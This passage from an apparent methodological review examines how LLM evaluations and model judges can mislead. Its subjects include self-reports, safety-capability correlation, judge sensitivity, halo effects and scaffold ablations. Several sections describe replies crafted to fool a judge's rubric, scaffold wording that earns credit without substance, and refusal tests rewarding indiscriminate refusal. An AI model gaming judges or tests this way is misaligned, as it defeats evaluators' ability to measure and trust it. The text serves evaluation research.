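| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves were almost unrelated to those ratings. The mean correlation was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it far more guarded. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the result for guardedness, because those ratings were reliable enough to allow a correlation of up to about 0.78. Verbosity is a partial exception, but its confidence interval includes zero,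 and self-reported verbosity correlated only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote.

The questionnaire's results also depended on the question format. Besides the rating items, Contreras had written items that described a scenario and offered four courses of action. The two kinds of item ranked the models in unrelated orders even when they targeted the same tendency (mean correlation −0.07). The high reliability therefore applies to only one format, and the gap might be partly a difference between answering surveys and chatting. With 25 models, many of them related, the study also had little power to detect a moderate correlation for any single trait.

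A scaffold that makes a model comment on its own reasoning produces self-reports, such as the line "I have reviewed this answer and it is free of flattery" in the restaurant example. Contreras found that a model can describe itself very consistently without the description predicting what it does. Contreras asked about general tendencies rather than particular replies, so the study doesn't show that statements like the flattery line are usually false. But an evaluator who gives credit for that line still needs separate evidence that the advice changed.

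A model judge may not supply that evidence. On responsiveness, the self-reports agreed much better with the judges (0.53) than with people (0.18), although all the ratings concerned the same set of replies. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not remove the agreement with the judges. Contreras treats this as only suggestive, because the difference was just significant (p = 0.04) in a single uncorrected test and the data can't rule out one common trait behind all three sets of scores. Still, an evaluator with only self-reports and model judges would have reported good convergent validity for responsiveness.

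### Separating capability from size

Factor analysis can also mislead when the scores come from tasks with right answers. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 open models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. The standard latent factor model writes a model's scores as

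x = Lf + e

where x is the list of scores, f the model's unobserved capabilities, L the weight of each capability in each task, and e error. The analyst supplies only the scores, and the procedure finds the capabilities that best explain why some tasks rise and fall together. Larger language models tend to do better at nearly everything, so a factor can end up tracking size. Human test-takers have no equivalent of a parameter count, and the method did not have to allow for one.

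In the standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and model size explained 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns's description of the factor as a proxy for size seems too strong, since size left more than half of that variation unexplained. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48.

The structured capabilities model that Kearns proposes makes two changes. It lets size influence each capability,

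f = w log n + u

where n is the number of parameters, w the effect of size and u whatever size doesn't predict. It also replaces the straight line between capability and score with an S-shaped curve that starts at the score for guessing and levels off at 100%. The dominant factor then breaks up into three main ones, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The tasks group fairly sensibly: simple counting and parsing, then reasoning and common sense, then problems with many steps.

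In the thesis's own comparison, a version with the curve but no size term produced nearly the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. This suggests that the size term was not needed to show that the dominant factor was an illusion, though Kearns credits it with doing so. A better reason to include size is that it improved the two measures of fit that penalise extra parameters, although it slightly worsened the others.

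To test prediction, Kearns held out each of the 19 tasks in turn, estimated capabilities from the other 18, fitted their relation to the held-out task on the lowest 80% of its scores, and predicted the top 20%. The structured model was compared with model size alone and with observational scaling laws, an existing method that summarises benchmark scores without allowing for measurement error. The mean squared error averaged 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for the scaling laws and 3.561 for size alone. The structured model beat the scaling laws on 12 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the average advantage came from a single task on temporal sequences. The structured model therefore predicts much better than size alone, but may be no better than the scaling laws.

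Adding a prompt doesn't change a model's parameter count, so size can't explain a scaffold's gain. But differences in model size can mislead an evaluator who defends a benchmark by its correlation with other benchmarks across models. None of Kearns's tasks concerned safety, where the same confusion has caused more argument.

### Safety scores and general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title term for presenting capability improvements as safety progress. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score per model, using the weighted sum that varied most across models (the first principal component), and correlated it with scores on safety benchmarks, all scored so that higher meant safer. Among the chat models of the time, the correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat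 common misconceptions. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at only about 0.68 on average.

Resistance to sycophancy, by contrast, correlated −0.67 with capability, so more capable models tended to flatter more. Ren and colleagues suggest that benchmarks of knowledge may track capability while benchmarks of propensity, meaning what a model tends to do, may not, but they caution against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation. Small changes to a test can change the correlation substantially. On BBQ, a test of social bias, it was 0.77 for questions whose text settles the answer and −0.37 for ambiguous ones. A low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since a test that measured nothing would also have one.

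A high correlation doesn't make a benchmark bad either, because some safety properties ought to rise with capability. A model can't warn a user about a dangerous plan if it doesn't understand the plan, and a more capable system should cause fewer accidents through incompetence. In the earlier formula for shared-method variance, the true correlation ρ between safety and capability may be high. Ren and colleagues go too far when they infer from a high correlation that a benchmark likely measures capability instead of safety. Their case is stronger as advice about research, because a higher score is poor evidence that safety work achieved anything if ordinary progress would have raised the score anyway. A scaffold that raises an ethics score by making the model read more carefully may be worth using, but its developer shouldn't call the gain a moral improvement.

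Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, later examined four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether the record of an agent's actions is unsafe. How strongly the results correlated with capability depended on the scoring rule. The average of accuracy on safe records and accuracy on unsafe records correlated 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but accuracy on safe records alone correlated only 0.16. The benchmark's official score also rewards calling records unsafe indiscriminately. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though those five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree.

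Wang and colleagues then removed the part of each score that general knowledge could predict and correlated what was left. Avoiding harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a test of agents, still correlated 0.72 with resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), which is convergent evidence about harmful compliance that general knowledge doesn't explain. They found no significant remaining link between the safety scores and success at ordinary customer-service tasks. But with about 20 models they could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.62, so they don't claim discriminant validity. If knowledge makes a model safer, the adjustment can also remove some real safety from its score.

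Desai and colleagues sorted 39 safety benchmarks and 17 capability benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, then compared how they ranked 53 models. Rankings from safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, either because some of the benchmarks are invalid or because their makers meant different things by the same word. Rankings from capability benchmarks often agreed as closely across labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, as within them. BBQ's accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks, yet this score is often the only measure of bias that developers report for recent commercial releases.

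*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed the scores of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and needed three factors to describe them. Two tests of refusing harmful requests correlated 0.89 with each other, but both correlated between −0.67 and −0.77 with a test of answering harmless requests that sound harmful. Much of what the refusal tests share may therefore be a readiness to refuse anything, which would make their high correlation weaker evidence of convergent validity than it appears. An evaluator who tested a scaffold on those two tests alone could mistake extra refusals for better judgement.

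*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found a more unified structure, in which 37 alignment behaviours formed a general factor. The study measured all 37 in a single framework, so a shared method could have contributed to the factor. The different results may also reflect the choice of behaviours.

### A proposed matrix without data

Existing benchmarks rarely allow Campbell and Fiske's full design, because benchmark makers didn't vary concept and format systematically. Desai and colleagues had to compare groups of benchmarks instead. They could come closer to the original design only for the few concepts that several kinds of test cover, such as racial and gender bias.

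*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod framework for language models. An embedding model turns each reply into a point in space, so that replies with similar meanings should lie close together. Alignment is the distance from the average reply to a reference point, and expressiveness is how widely the replies spread. Instability is how far the replies move when the evaluator paraphrases or translates the question or assigns the model a persona. The framework splits an observed movement into trait, method and error, as in the earlier sum.

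Sakhawat and colleagues did not test the framework on data. Their matrix has traits as rows and methods as columns, but its cells contain the names of metrics, whereas Campbell and Fiske's contained correlations. They describe the three dimensions as independent without showing that they are. They also treat movement under paraphrase both as the method effect to remove and as a sign of the trait "instability". If instability is a trait, the evaluator needs another way to measure it before the matrix can separate trait from method.

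One of the nine metrics, the Reasoning Stability Score, would apply directly to scaffolds. It takes the average movement under paraphrase when the model reasons step by step and divides it by the movement when the model answers directly. A value below 1 is supposed to show that reasoning stabilises the answer. The stakeholder prompt could lower this score just by giving every reply the same headings, which might bring the points closer together even if the verdicts still varied. The framework also excludes logic, arithmetic and code, where outcome checks are easiest to obtain.

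### From differences between models to changes within one

Most of these studies compare models, and fewer of those models are independent than the totals suggest. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between accuracy on R-Judge's safe records and safety on AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets of the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Leaving out a single developer's models gave correlations from −0.22 to 0.39, depending on which developer was left out.

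Larger collections include many closely related models. Kearns's 4,395 models have only 64 distinct architectures, and in an earlier study that the thesis discusses, Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models from the same leaderboard project to 591 by removing redundant ones. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so counting them as independent makes an estimate look more precise than it is. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole model families when they calculated uncertainty. However, resampling can't reveal a tendency that all models have learned from similar text, because a tendency that doesn't vary between models produces no correlation.

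Even a perfect estimate across models wouldn't show how a scaffold affects a single model. One measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, is the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. Ren and colleagues found that this score correlated 0.96 with accuracy across chat models, so it ranked them almost as accuracy would. They note that it may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. A scaffold evaluator could use it this way if accuracy stayed the same with and without the scaffold.

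A judge that agrees with outcome checks when many models all write in plain paragraphs may still misjudge one model's replies after a scaffold adds headings to them.

Serapio-García and colleagues changed the prompt while keeping the model the same. Their prompts described a persona with adjectives such as "talkative", at nine levels of intensity. In 11 of 12 models, the questionnaire scores closely followed the requested level (correlations of 0.80 or more). But the prompt named the same trait that the questionnaire measured, so a model could produce matching scores by repeating its instructions. The researchers also had models write social media posts under such prompts, and the requested personality affected the posts. The posts are better evidence than the questionnaire because they are a different kind of output, but they still show a model playing a part that the prompt described.

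## How model judges respond to wording instead of substance

If a model judge's rubric includes whether the reply checks for flattery, a line headed "Flattery check" is the easiest evidence to find. Relying on such wording probably works quite often in ordinary replies, because a model that brings up flattery or uncertainty unprompted usually has something to say about it. But the stakeholder prompt puts these words into every reply, whatever the advice, so a judge that still treats them as evidence will give points for the wording alone, as İşcan's judge did for Popperian labels.

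A reply can match the rubric's wording and still deserve credit. "I'm uncertain whether your figures are right" uses the rubric's own word and meets a criterion about stating uncertainty. The match becomes a problem when the words meet the criterion but don't serve its purpose. In the restaurant example, "Uncertainty: moderate, as with any investment" states an uncertainty but gives the user no information about this restaurant.

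An evaluator can test what a judge responds to by editing replies. For example, the second restaurant reply advised against investing everything. If the evaluator adds the heading "Flattery check" but leaves the advice alone, the verdict on flattery should stay the same. If the evaluator changes the advice to "go ahead" and as little else as possible, the verdict should change. A judge that responds only to wording could change its verdict in the first case and keep it in the second.

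### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn these two kinds of edit into a pair of measurements. Hold the criterion fixed, and write J(x) for the judge's verdict on a text x and T(x) for the same text after an edit. Then

S = Pr[J(T(x)) = J(x)], over edits that leave the correct verdict unchanged

R = Pr[J(T(x)) ≠ J(x)], over edits that change the correct verdict

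S is the judge's invariance and R is its sensitivity. This S is a probability, unlike the observed score S in the earlier sum. For a perfect judge, both would equal 1. The criterion determines which group an edit belongs to. Making a reply more polite, for example, shouldn't affect its score for honesty but may well affect its score for tact. The size of an edit doesn't determine its group, since deleting one "not" can reverse a claim and rewriting a whole paragraph can leave it intact.

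S and R don't limit each other because they come from separate sets of edits. A judge that approves everything never changes its verdict, so it has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while a judge that reverses its verdict after any edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Chen and colleagues prove that every other combination is possible too. Averaging S and R would give both of these useless judges 0.5, the same score as a judge that tosses a coin.

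The proof still allows S and R to trade off in practice. If an evaluator counts smaller differences in a judge's grades as a change of verdict, R rises and S falls. Chen and colleagues therefore asked every judge for a grade, applied their own cut-offs, and compared the judges at cut-offs that kept S at 0.90 or higher.

Their experiment concerned whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widened the scope of a claim, such as from one river basin to all basins. Others made the claim stronger by deleting a hedge such as "may" or adding a word such as "substantially". The control edits changed only the format, the register or the order of clauses. One language model wrote the edits and a model from another family checked them. Three people then decided whether each edit had changed how much the sentence claimed, without knowing which version was the original. By majority,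 they confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the verdict and 96 of the 190 controls.

On average, the seven judges kept their verdicts after nearly all the control edits (S = 0.945) but changed them after only about a third of the edits that should have changed them (R = 0.319).

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Yes | 0.445 |
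| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Yes | 0.445 |
| Remove the conditions of the finding | Yes | 0.379 |
| Restate one observation as a general fact | Yes | 0.358 |
| Widen the population | Yes | 0.299 |
| Add an intensifier | Yes | 0.235 |
| Remove a hedge | Yes | 0.210 |
| Reorder clauses | No | 0.084 |
| Change the register | No | 0.053 |
| Change the format | No | 0.029 |

Sensitivity ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. All seven judges reacted more often to changes in scope (0.383 on average) than to changes in strength (0.262). The low sensitivity to hedges is a problem when evaluating any scaffold that asks a model to state its uncertainty, because a judge that seldom reacts when a claim loses its hedge may also fail to reward a model for hedging in the right places.

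These rates matter for a scaffold because rewording can affect every reply, while real improvements may affect only some. Suppose the rates carry over to advice. A scaffold that only rewords every reply could change 5.5% of the verdicts, a gain of 5.5 points if every change went in its favour. Now suppose another scaffold improves 20% of replies enough that they should pass instead of fail. The judge would register about 32% of those improvements, a gain of 6.4 points. An evaluator could hardly tell from the scores which scaffold had improved the replies.

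Chen and colleagues argue that their result doesn't come from a weak set of judges, since even the best one missed more than two in five changes. But the seven judges were mostly their developers' smaller or cheaper models, so a stronger judge might do much better. The high value of S also needs careful interpretation because it doesn't cover added length, which is among the most common effects of a scaffold. The experiment was meant to include two controls that added length, but Chen and colleagues dropped both because the annotators couldn't agree whether the additions left the claim unchanged.

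### Labels that surface features can predict

Developers usually validate a judge by checking how often it agrees with existing labels. Chen and colleagues tested whether such labels can reveal a judge that relies only on surface features. They used simple predictors, trained on features such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedges, to choose the preferred reply in each pair. Random guessing would be correct half the time. The predictors were correct on 54.7% of pairs in RM-Bench, 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% in MT-Bench, where the labels are human votes.

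Chen and colleagues say this range of 55% to 67% covers five public sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single replies rather than pairs to choose from. The surface features predicted those ratings only slightly better than chance.

RewardBench was designed to keep the preferred reply from being the longer one, so that a preference for length would not raise scores. This precaution introduced the opposite bias, so always choosing the shorter reply is correct on 59.7% of its pairs.

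The sensible baseline for a judge's agreement with human votes is the score of a surface predictor, not 50%. A surface predictor can match 67% of the MT-Bench votes, so a judge that matches 85% must be using something else as well. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that high agreement is not evidence of a valid evaluation is therefore stronger than their results support. Surface features can also predict votes for good reasons, since people may prefer a longer reply because it explains more, but that doesn't help an evaluator whose scaffold adds length without explanation.

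### Predicting the verdict from the rubric alone

A classifier can also predict a judge's verdict without seeing the reply. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, used HealthBench, in which clinicians wrote separate criteria for each of 5,000 medical conversations. Four small models answered, and a fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, judged whether each answer met each criterion. Bagaria and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict the verdict from the text of the criterion alone. They did better than chance, scoring above 0.5 on standard measures and above 0.8 in some cases. The same held for ResearchRubrics, a set of criteria for answers to research questions.

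Even if a judge made no mistakes, a classifier could predict many of its verdicts by learning which criteria are hard. Most answers will probably meet a criterion such as "advises the patient to see a doctor", and most will miss one that demands the exact starting dose of a second-line drug. Bagaria and colleagues recognise that item difficulty might explain their result, so they also compared verdicts within pairs.

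For each of 493 conversations, another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge's verdict reversed as expected in only 37.7% of the pairs. In a second test, Mistral-7B reversed the meaning of the criterion while the answer stayed the same. The verdict then reversed in 16.8% of cases for answers by Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Llama.

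Pairing removes differences between items, but an item's difficulty can still affect the results through the model that wrote the answers. If Mistral-7B couldn't meet a hard medical criterion, both of its answers fail and the judge's unchanged verdict is correct. Reversed criteria have a similar problem, because an answer that never mentions aspirin fails "recommends aspirin" and, depending on the wording, may also fail "warns against aspirin". Bagaria and colleagues checked their pairs by hand, but they acknowledge that errors in constructing the answers and ambiguous criteria may have contributed to their results. Chen and colleagues had three people label every edit and found that 42 of their 288 intended changes didn't have the intended effect.

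Bagaria and colleagues also tested only one judge, with 7 billion parameters. They write that the problem is not one of model capacity, but they can't know whether a larger judge would have followed the answers better. The 37.7% is good evidence that a small judge can fail badly at its basic task, but it isn't an estimate for the judges that developers use now.

A scaffold evaluation uses the same rubric with and without the scaffold, so a verdict that depends only on the rubric is the same in both conditions and does not affect the measured gain. But the more the rubric determines the verdict, the less the judge can respond to the reply, which can hide a real improvement.

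### Halo between criteria

A judge may score a tidy reply higher for honesty as well as for organisation because the reply looks careful. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) audited 12 model judges on 2,377 student essays and found that this halo effect is harder to establish than it seems. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting any data.

The main set consisted of 977 Portuguese essays, which the judges scored on five official competencies. Good writers tend to do well on all five, so the scores would correlate even without a halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a model that estimates each essay's quality, each judge's severity and each competency's difficulty. The residual is the part of a score that these estimates don't explain. If a judge's residuals on different competencies rise and fall together, the judge may be scoring some essays higher overall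 than their quality justifies. The average correlation between residuals was 0.264, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

The registered hypothesis was that judges show more halo than trained people. Sunkavalli took the human figure from two sets of English essays, each scored by two trained raters, whose residuals correlated 0.148 on average. The judges' figure exceeded this by slightly more than the required margin of 0.10. But the two figures came from different essays in different languages, scored on different criteria. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the English essays on the human raters' criteria, and analysed people and judges together.

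| English essay set | Judges: median (range) | The two trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 (0.07 to 0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 (0.27 to 0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The second analysis reversed the result, as no judge in either set showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Sunkavalli accepts the second analysis over the first and concludes that there is no credible evidence of excess halo in judges, but still regards the question as open. The second analysis was not part of the registered plan and might not have been run if the first had come out the other way. The statistic is also unstable. The same human raters had residual correlations between 0.00 and 0.26 when analysed alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when analysed together with the judges.

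Even if the reversal holds, a judge that shows no more halo effect than a trained person may still show a good deal of it. For a scaffold evaluation, whether the scaffold triggers the effect matters more than how the judge compares with people. None of these essays was judged both with and without the kind of headings a scaffold adds, so they don't test this.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report much higher correlations in *Brittlebench*. Their study mainly measures how small prompt changes affect benchmark scores, but they also had GPT-5 rate Claude Opus 4.5's written reasoning. In response to a single prompt, GPT-5 scored each piece of reasoning from 0 to 100 for logical coherence, completeness, clarity and justification of the answer, and gave an overall score. All the scores correlated at 0.9 or more, so the researchers kept only the overall score.

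That looks like an extreme halo, but raw correlations can't prove it is one, because traits that really do go together also correlate highly. Reasoning that breaks off halfway, for example, is incomplete, hard to follow and a poor justification. In the essay data, before Sunkavalli removed the effect of essay quality, the judges' scores on different competencies correlated between 0.48 and 0.79, and those of the trained raters in the English sets between 0.54 and 0.74.

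The *Brittlebench* prompt may also have created a halo effect. It told GPT-5 to ignore whether the answer was right but also gave it the correct answer. The prompt left out the model's final answer, but the reasoning would often show which answer it was heading toward, and a wrong answer could lower all four scores. Romanou and colleagues support the scores by pointing out that higher-scoring reasoning led to correct answers more often, but this is weak support if GPT-5 could compare the reasoning with the correct answer.

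Whatever the cause, the four scores carried little more information than one. Editing the reasoning could distinguish between the possible explanations. For example, if an evaluator deletes a step but leaves the remaining sentences as clear as before, the completeness score should fall and the clarity score should stay the same.

### Separating the criteria

The easiest remedy is to change the judge's instructions. The grading prompt in *QUBRIC* (2026), a method for training models on rubric scores, tells the judge to score concepts instead of exact terms, ignore length, and keep the score on one criterion from influencing another. For example, the judge would accept "SA/V ratio" for "surface-area-to-volume ratio". This mainly helps good replies that use different words, such as the second restaurant reply. The prompt also forbids credit for concepts that the judge must fill in, which might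 stop some empty labels from scoring.

A model judge may not follow its instructions. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked a model to pad sentences without changing what they claimed. The model kept adding phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim, and three revisions of the prompt failed to stop it. A program that searched for such phrases worked better, and the share of padded sentences that most annotators thought had changed the claim fell from 67.4% to 10.9%. That model was writing, not judging, but evaluators have the same reason to test whether a judge follows its prompt.

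Another option is to score each criterion in a separate call that leaves out the others, so that the scores can't influence one another. Sunkavalli tried this with six of the cheaper judges. The median correlation between residuals fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges. The test was exploratory, and it measured the halo effect, not accuracy. Each call still contains the whole reply, so headings can influence every score.

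RAND researchers Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five grading methods on four expert-graded benchmarks, using five models. A single rubric reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points, the largest and most consistent reduction of any method. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria did consistently worse than the simpler methods. This goes against a common view that breaking a judgement into independently checkable items makes it more reliable, as expressed for instance in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026).

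Both results can be right because Dev and colleagues measured how close a score came to an expert's, while Sunkavalli measured whether a judge's scores on different criteria were independent. A judge could give accurate totals even if its honesty and clarity scores affect each other, or it could score each criterion independently but less accurately. If a developer claims only that the stakeholder prompt improves advice overall, the RAND result favours a single rubric. To claim that the prompt specifically reduces flattery, the developer needs a flattery score that doesn't rise just because the reply looks well organised, so a separate call is worthwhile. An evaluator could use both methods, but would still have to check each on scaffolded replies.

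### When judges agree for the wrong reasons

When several judges disagree, the rubric may be unclear. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether rewriting the unclear parts fixes the problem, using five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They split each rubric into small criteria, found the ones on which the judges disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite only those. They used human labels only to evaluate the result, not to choose or edit criteria.

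On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, rewriting the contested criteria raised agreement among the judges by 0.069, from 0.577 to about 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The choice of criteria mattered, since rewriting an equal number of others had almost no effect. But the judges' agreement with the experts changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and on a set of chat dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved by the standards Han and Kim had set in advance.

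A clearer rubric can lead the judges to read a criterion the same way, so they agree more with each other even if their shared reading is no closer to what the experts meant. The rewritten rubric may also have defined quality better than the original guidelines, which the experts had used. In that case, the judges could improve without agreeing more with the experts. The data can't rule this out, but an evaluator who claims it needs other evidence that the new definition is better.

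Repeated scoring has the same limit. In Sunkavalli's audit, one or two runs were enough to make any judge's scores on the Portuguese essays highly repeatable. But on three of the four English sets, even the best judge came no closer to a trained rater than the second trained rater did.

Judges that correlate similarly with human scores can also differ widely in severity. The 12 judges' scores for the Portuguese essays all correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest judge scored the essays an average of 219 points lower than the most lenient, out of 1,000. Severity doesn't distort a scaffold comparison if it stays constant across both conditions, but it may change when the judge is updated. All five version changes that Sunkavalli studied shifted the scores, in one case by 133 points. If a developer scores the baseline before an update and the scaffold after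 it, the update could produce the whole gain.

A judge's severity can also vary with the quality of the essay. In two of the four English sets, the judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones, relative to a human rater, which would lead them to understate a real improvement. The third set showed no such pattern and the fourth showed the reverse, so an evaluator can't correct for this on a given test without human scores for that test.

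### Attacking each criterion

The remedies so far use ordinary replies, but a scaffold can produce replies that fit a criterion unusually well. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) deliberately search for such replies. For each criterion, one model writes replies meant to score highly while violating the criterion's intent, and the judge scores them from 0 to 10. A third model, which is not shown the judge's score or the method of attack, then checks whether each high-scoring reply is an exploit. The verified fool rate is the share of attacks that score at least 7 and that the third model confirms as exploits.

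The rate was 46.4% with rubrics that Roy and colleagues had derived from human preferences. They then let a model revise the criteria, for example by stating what not to reward, capping the score when something essential is missing, or replacing an abstract quality with something observable. The rate fell to 36.0%, while agreement among judges hardly changed (from 0.531 to 0.519). When they accepted a larger loss of agreement, to 0.488, the rate fell to 29.9%.

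Agreement among judges was a poor predictor of which rubrics were easy to exploit. Of the study's six rubric sources, the one with the lowest agreement (0.319) also had the lowest fool rate (29.7%), while the one with the second-highest agreement (0.558) had the highest fool rate (51.7%). A criterion that several judges apply in the same way may be easier to target.

The model that confirms exploits also makes mistakes. When it labeled a reply an exploit, a majority of three human annotators agreed 72.7% of the time. If that rate was the same before and after the revision, the true exploit rates would be closer to 34% and 26%, not counting any exploits the model missed. The revised criteria might also have changed which replies it mislabeled, in which case part of the improvement could be an artifact. A stronger attacker might find exploits that this one did not. The loopholes matter more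 when the same score is also used to train a model.

An evaluator of the stakeholder prompt could start by checking whether the prompt accidentally fools the judge. A rubric that gives the first restaurant reply full marks has failed even without a deliberate attack. Fixing that rubric wouldn't correct all of the judge's other errors. In *PReMISE*, the revision that cut the fool rate to 36.0% barely changed the judges' accuracy in predicting human preferences, which went from 65.0% to 64.9%.

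## Experiments that separate a scaffold's content from its structure and wording

To find out which part of a scaffold raised a score, researchers run an ablation, which means testing versions of the scaffold with parts removed or replaced. A better rubric can make the score more accurate, but it can't identify the part responsible. İşcan ran an ablation on the Popperian coding scaffold, scoring some versions with a rubric and others by running the programs.

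### A ladder of scaffolds

İşcan started with no scaffold and added one component at a time: first the headings alone (labels only), then a numbered procedure beneath them, then a formula for rating how severe a test is. A test is severe if an incorrect program would very probably fail it. The full scaffold adds further instructions, including some on "predictive risk". The placebo, generic programming advice, is not part of this sequence. İşcan committed the hypotheses and thresholds to a public code repository before collecting the data.

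If π(c) is the share of problems a model solves under condition c, the two main contrasts are

structure = π(labels only) − π(no scaffold)

content beyond labels = π(full) − π(labels only)

The structure contrast measures more than structure, because the labels-only version adds Popperian words and output instructions as well as sections. If the placebo, which gives generic advice without Popperian words, produces the same gain, the words weren't necessary. If the Popperian content has a real benefit, the full scaffold should also outperform the placebo.

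| Scaffold | Rubric score out of 20 | Strong model, one attempt | Very small model, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.62 | 95.1% | 34.8% |
| Labels only | 9.11 | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| Labels and procedure | 13.22 | not run | not run |
| Labels, procedure and severity formula | 14.00 | not run | not run |
| Full | 14.38 | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| Placebo | not reported | 96.9% | 54.3% |

The rubric scores rose at every step, and the average with the full scaffold was about three times the average without one. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, didn't know which version had produced each output. İşcan emphasises the numbered procedure, which added 4.11 points (p = 0.004). The headings alone added slightly more, 4.49 points, but İşcan had only an average score for the outputs without a scaffold and reports no significance test for that step. The severity formula added 0.78 points (p = 0.137), and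 the remaining instructions added 0.38.

The unit tests came from HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems with about 764 tests each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strong model, attempted 163 of them once under each condition. It solved 155 with no scaffold, 156 with labels only, 156 with the full scaffold and 158 with the placebo. İşcan had predicted that the full scaffold would add at least 5 points. The model failed only eight problems without a scaffold, so a perfect score would have added 4.9 points. This made the threshold impossible to reach, although İşcan describes it as nearly unreachable. An earlier pilot had suggested a gain of 14 points, but it used seven problems, so the gain came from a single problem.

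The benchmark causes the ceiling, and strong models can still respond to scaffolds on harder tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared three agent scaffolds on questions for tool-using assistants and found a 28-point spread for one of Anthropic's Opus models at the harder of two levels. That comparison can't show which parts of the scaffolds mattered.

The very small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, had plenty of room to improve. It made eight attempts at each problem, and İşcan counted the problem as solved if any attempt passed. The full and labels-only scaffolds each raised the share of problems solved by 22.0 points, and the placebo raised it by 19.5. With each of the first two scaffolds, the model solved 93 problems, including 12 that it did not solve with the other. The 95% confidence interval is −6.1 to 6.1 points for the difference between those two scaffolds, and −4.3 to 9.2 points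 for the full scaffold's advantage over the placebo. A moderate benefit from the Popperian content is therefore possible, but most of the gain came without it.

Everything beneath the headings added 5.27 points out of 20 to the judge's score but did not improve test results on either model. The judge would produce this pattern if it rewarded a Popperian style, but the two measures also used different tasks. The rubric scores come from three models' outputs on three cases that İşcan wrote by hand, while the tests used HumanEval+ problems. Scoring the HumanEval+ programs with the rubric as well would have removed that difference.

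### A score for labels alone

To check the judge directly, İşcan wrote a sentinel, an artificial output that contained the severity labels but no code and no procedure. The halo ratio compares its score with the average score of genuine outputs from the matching scaffold:

halo ratio = sentinel's score / average genuine score = 10 / 14.00 = 0.714

İşcan had set a ratio above 0.70 as the threshold for a halo effect, and the result barely exceeded it. A sentinel score of 9 would have given 0.64, and dividing the actual score of 10 by the full scaffold's average of 14.38 would have given 0.695. With one sentinel and one threshold, the formal verdict is fragile. But a judge that gives half marks to an output with no program in it has a problem wherever the threshold lies. The sentinel also scored higher than the average genuine output from the labels-only scaffold (9.11).

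The judge gave the sentinel these points despite a repeat reliability of 0.959, where 1 is perfect. Agreement among three judges was 0.544, below the conventional minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

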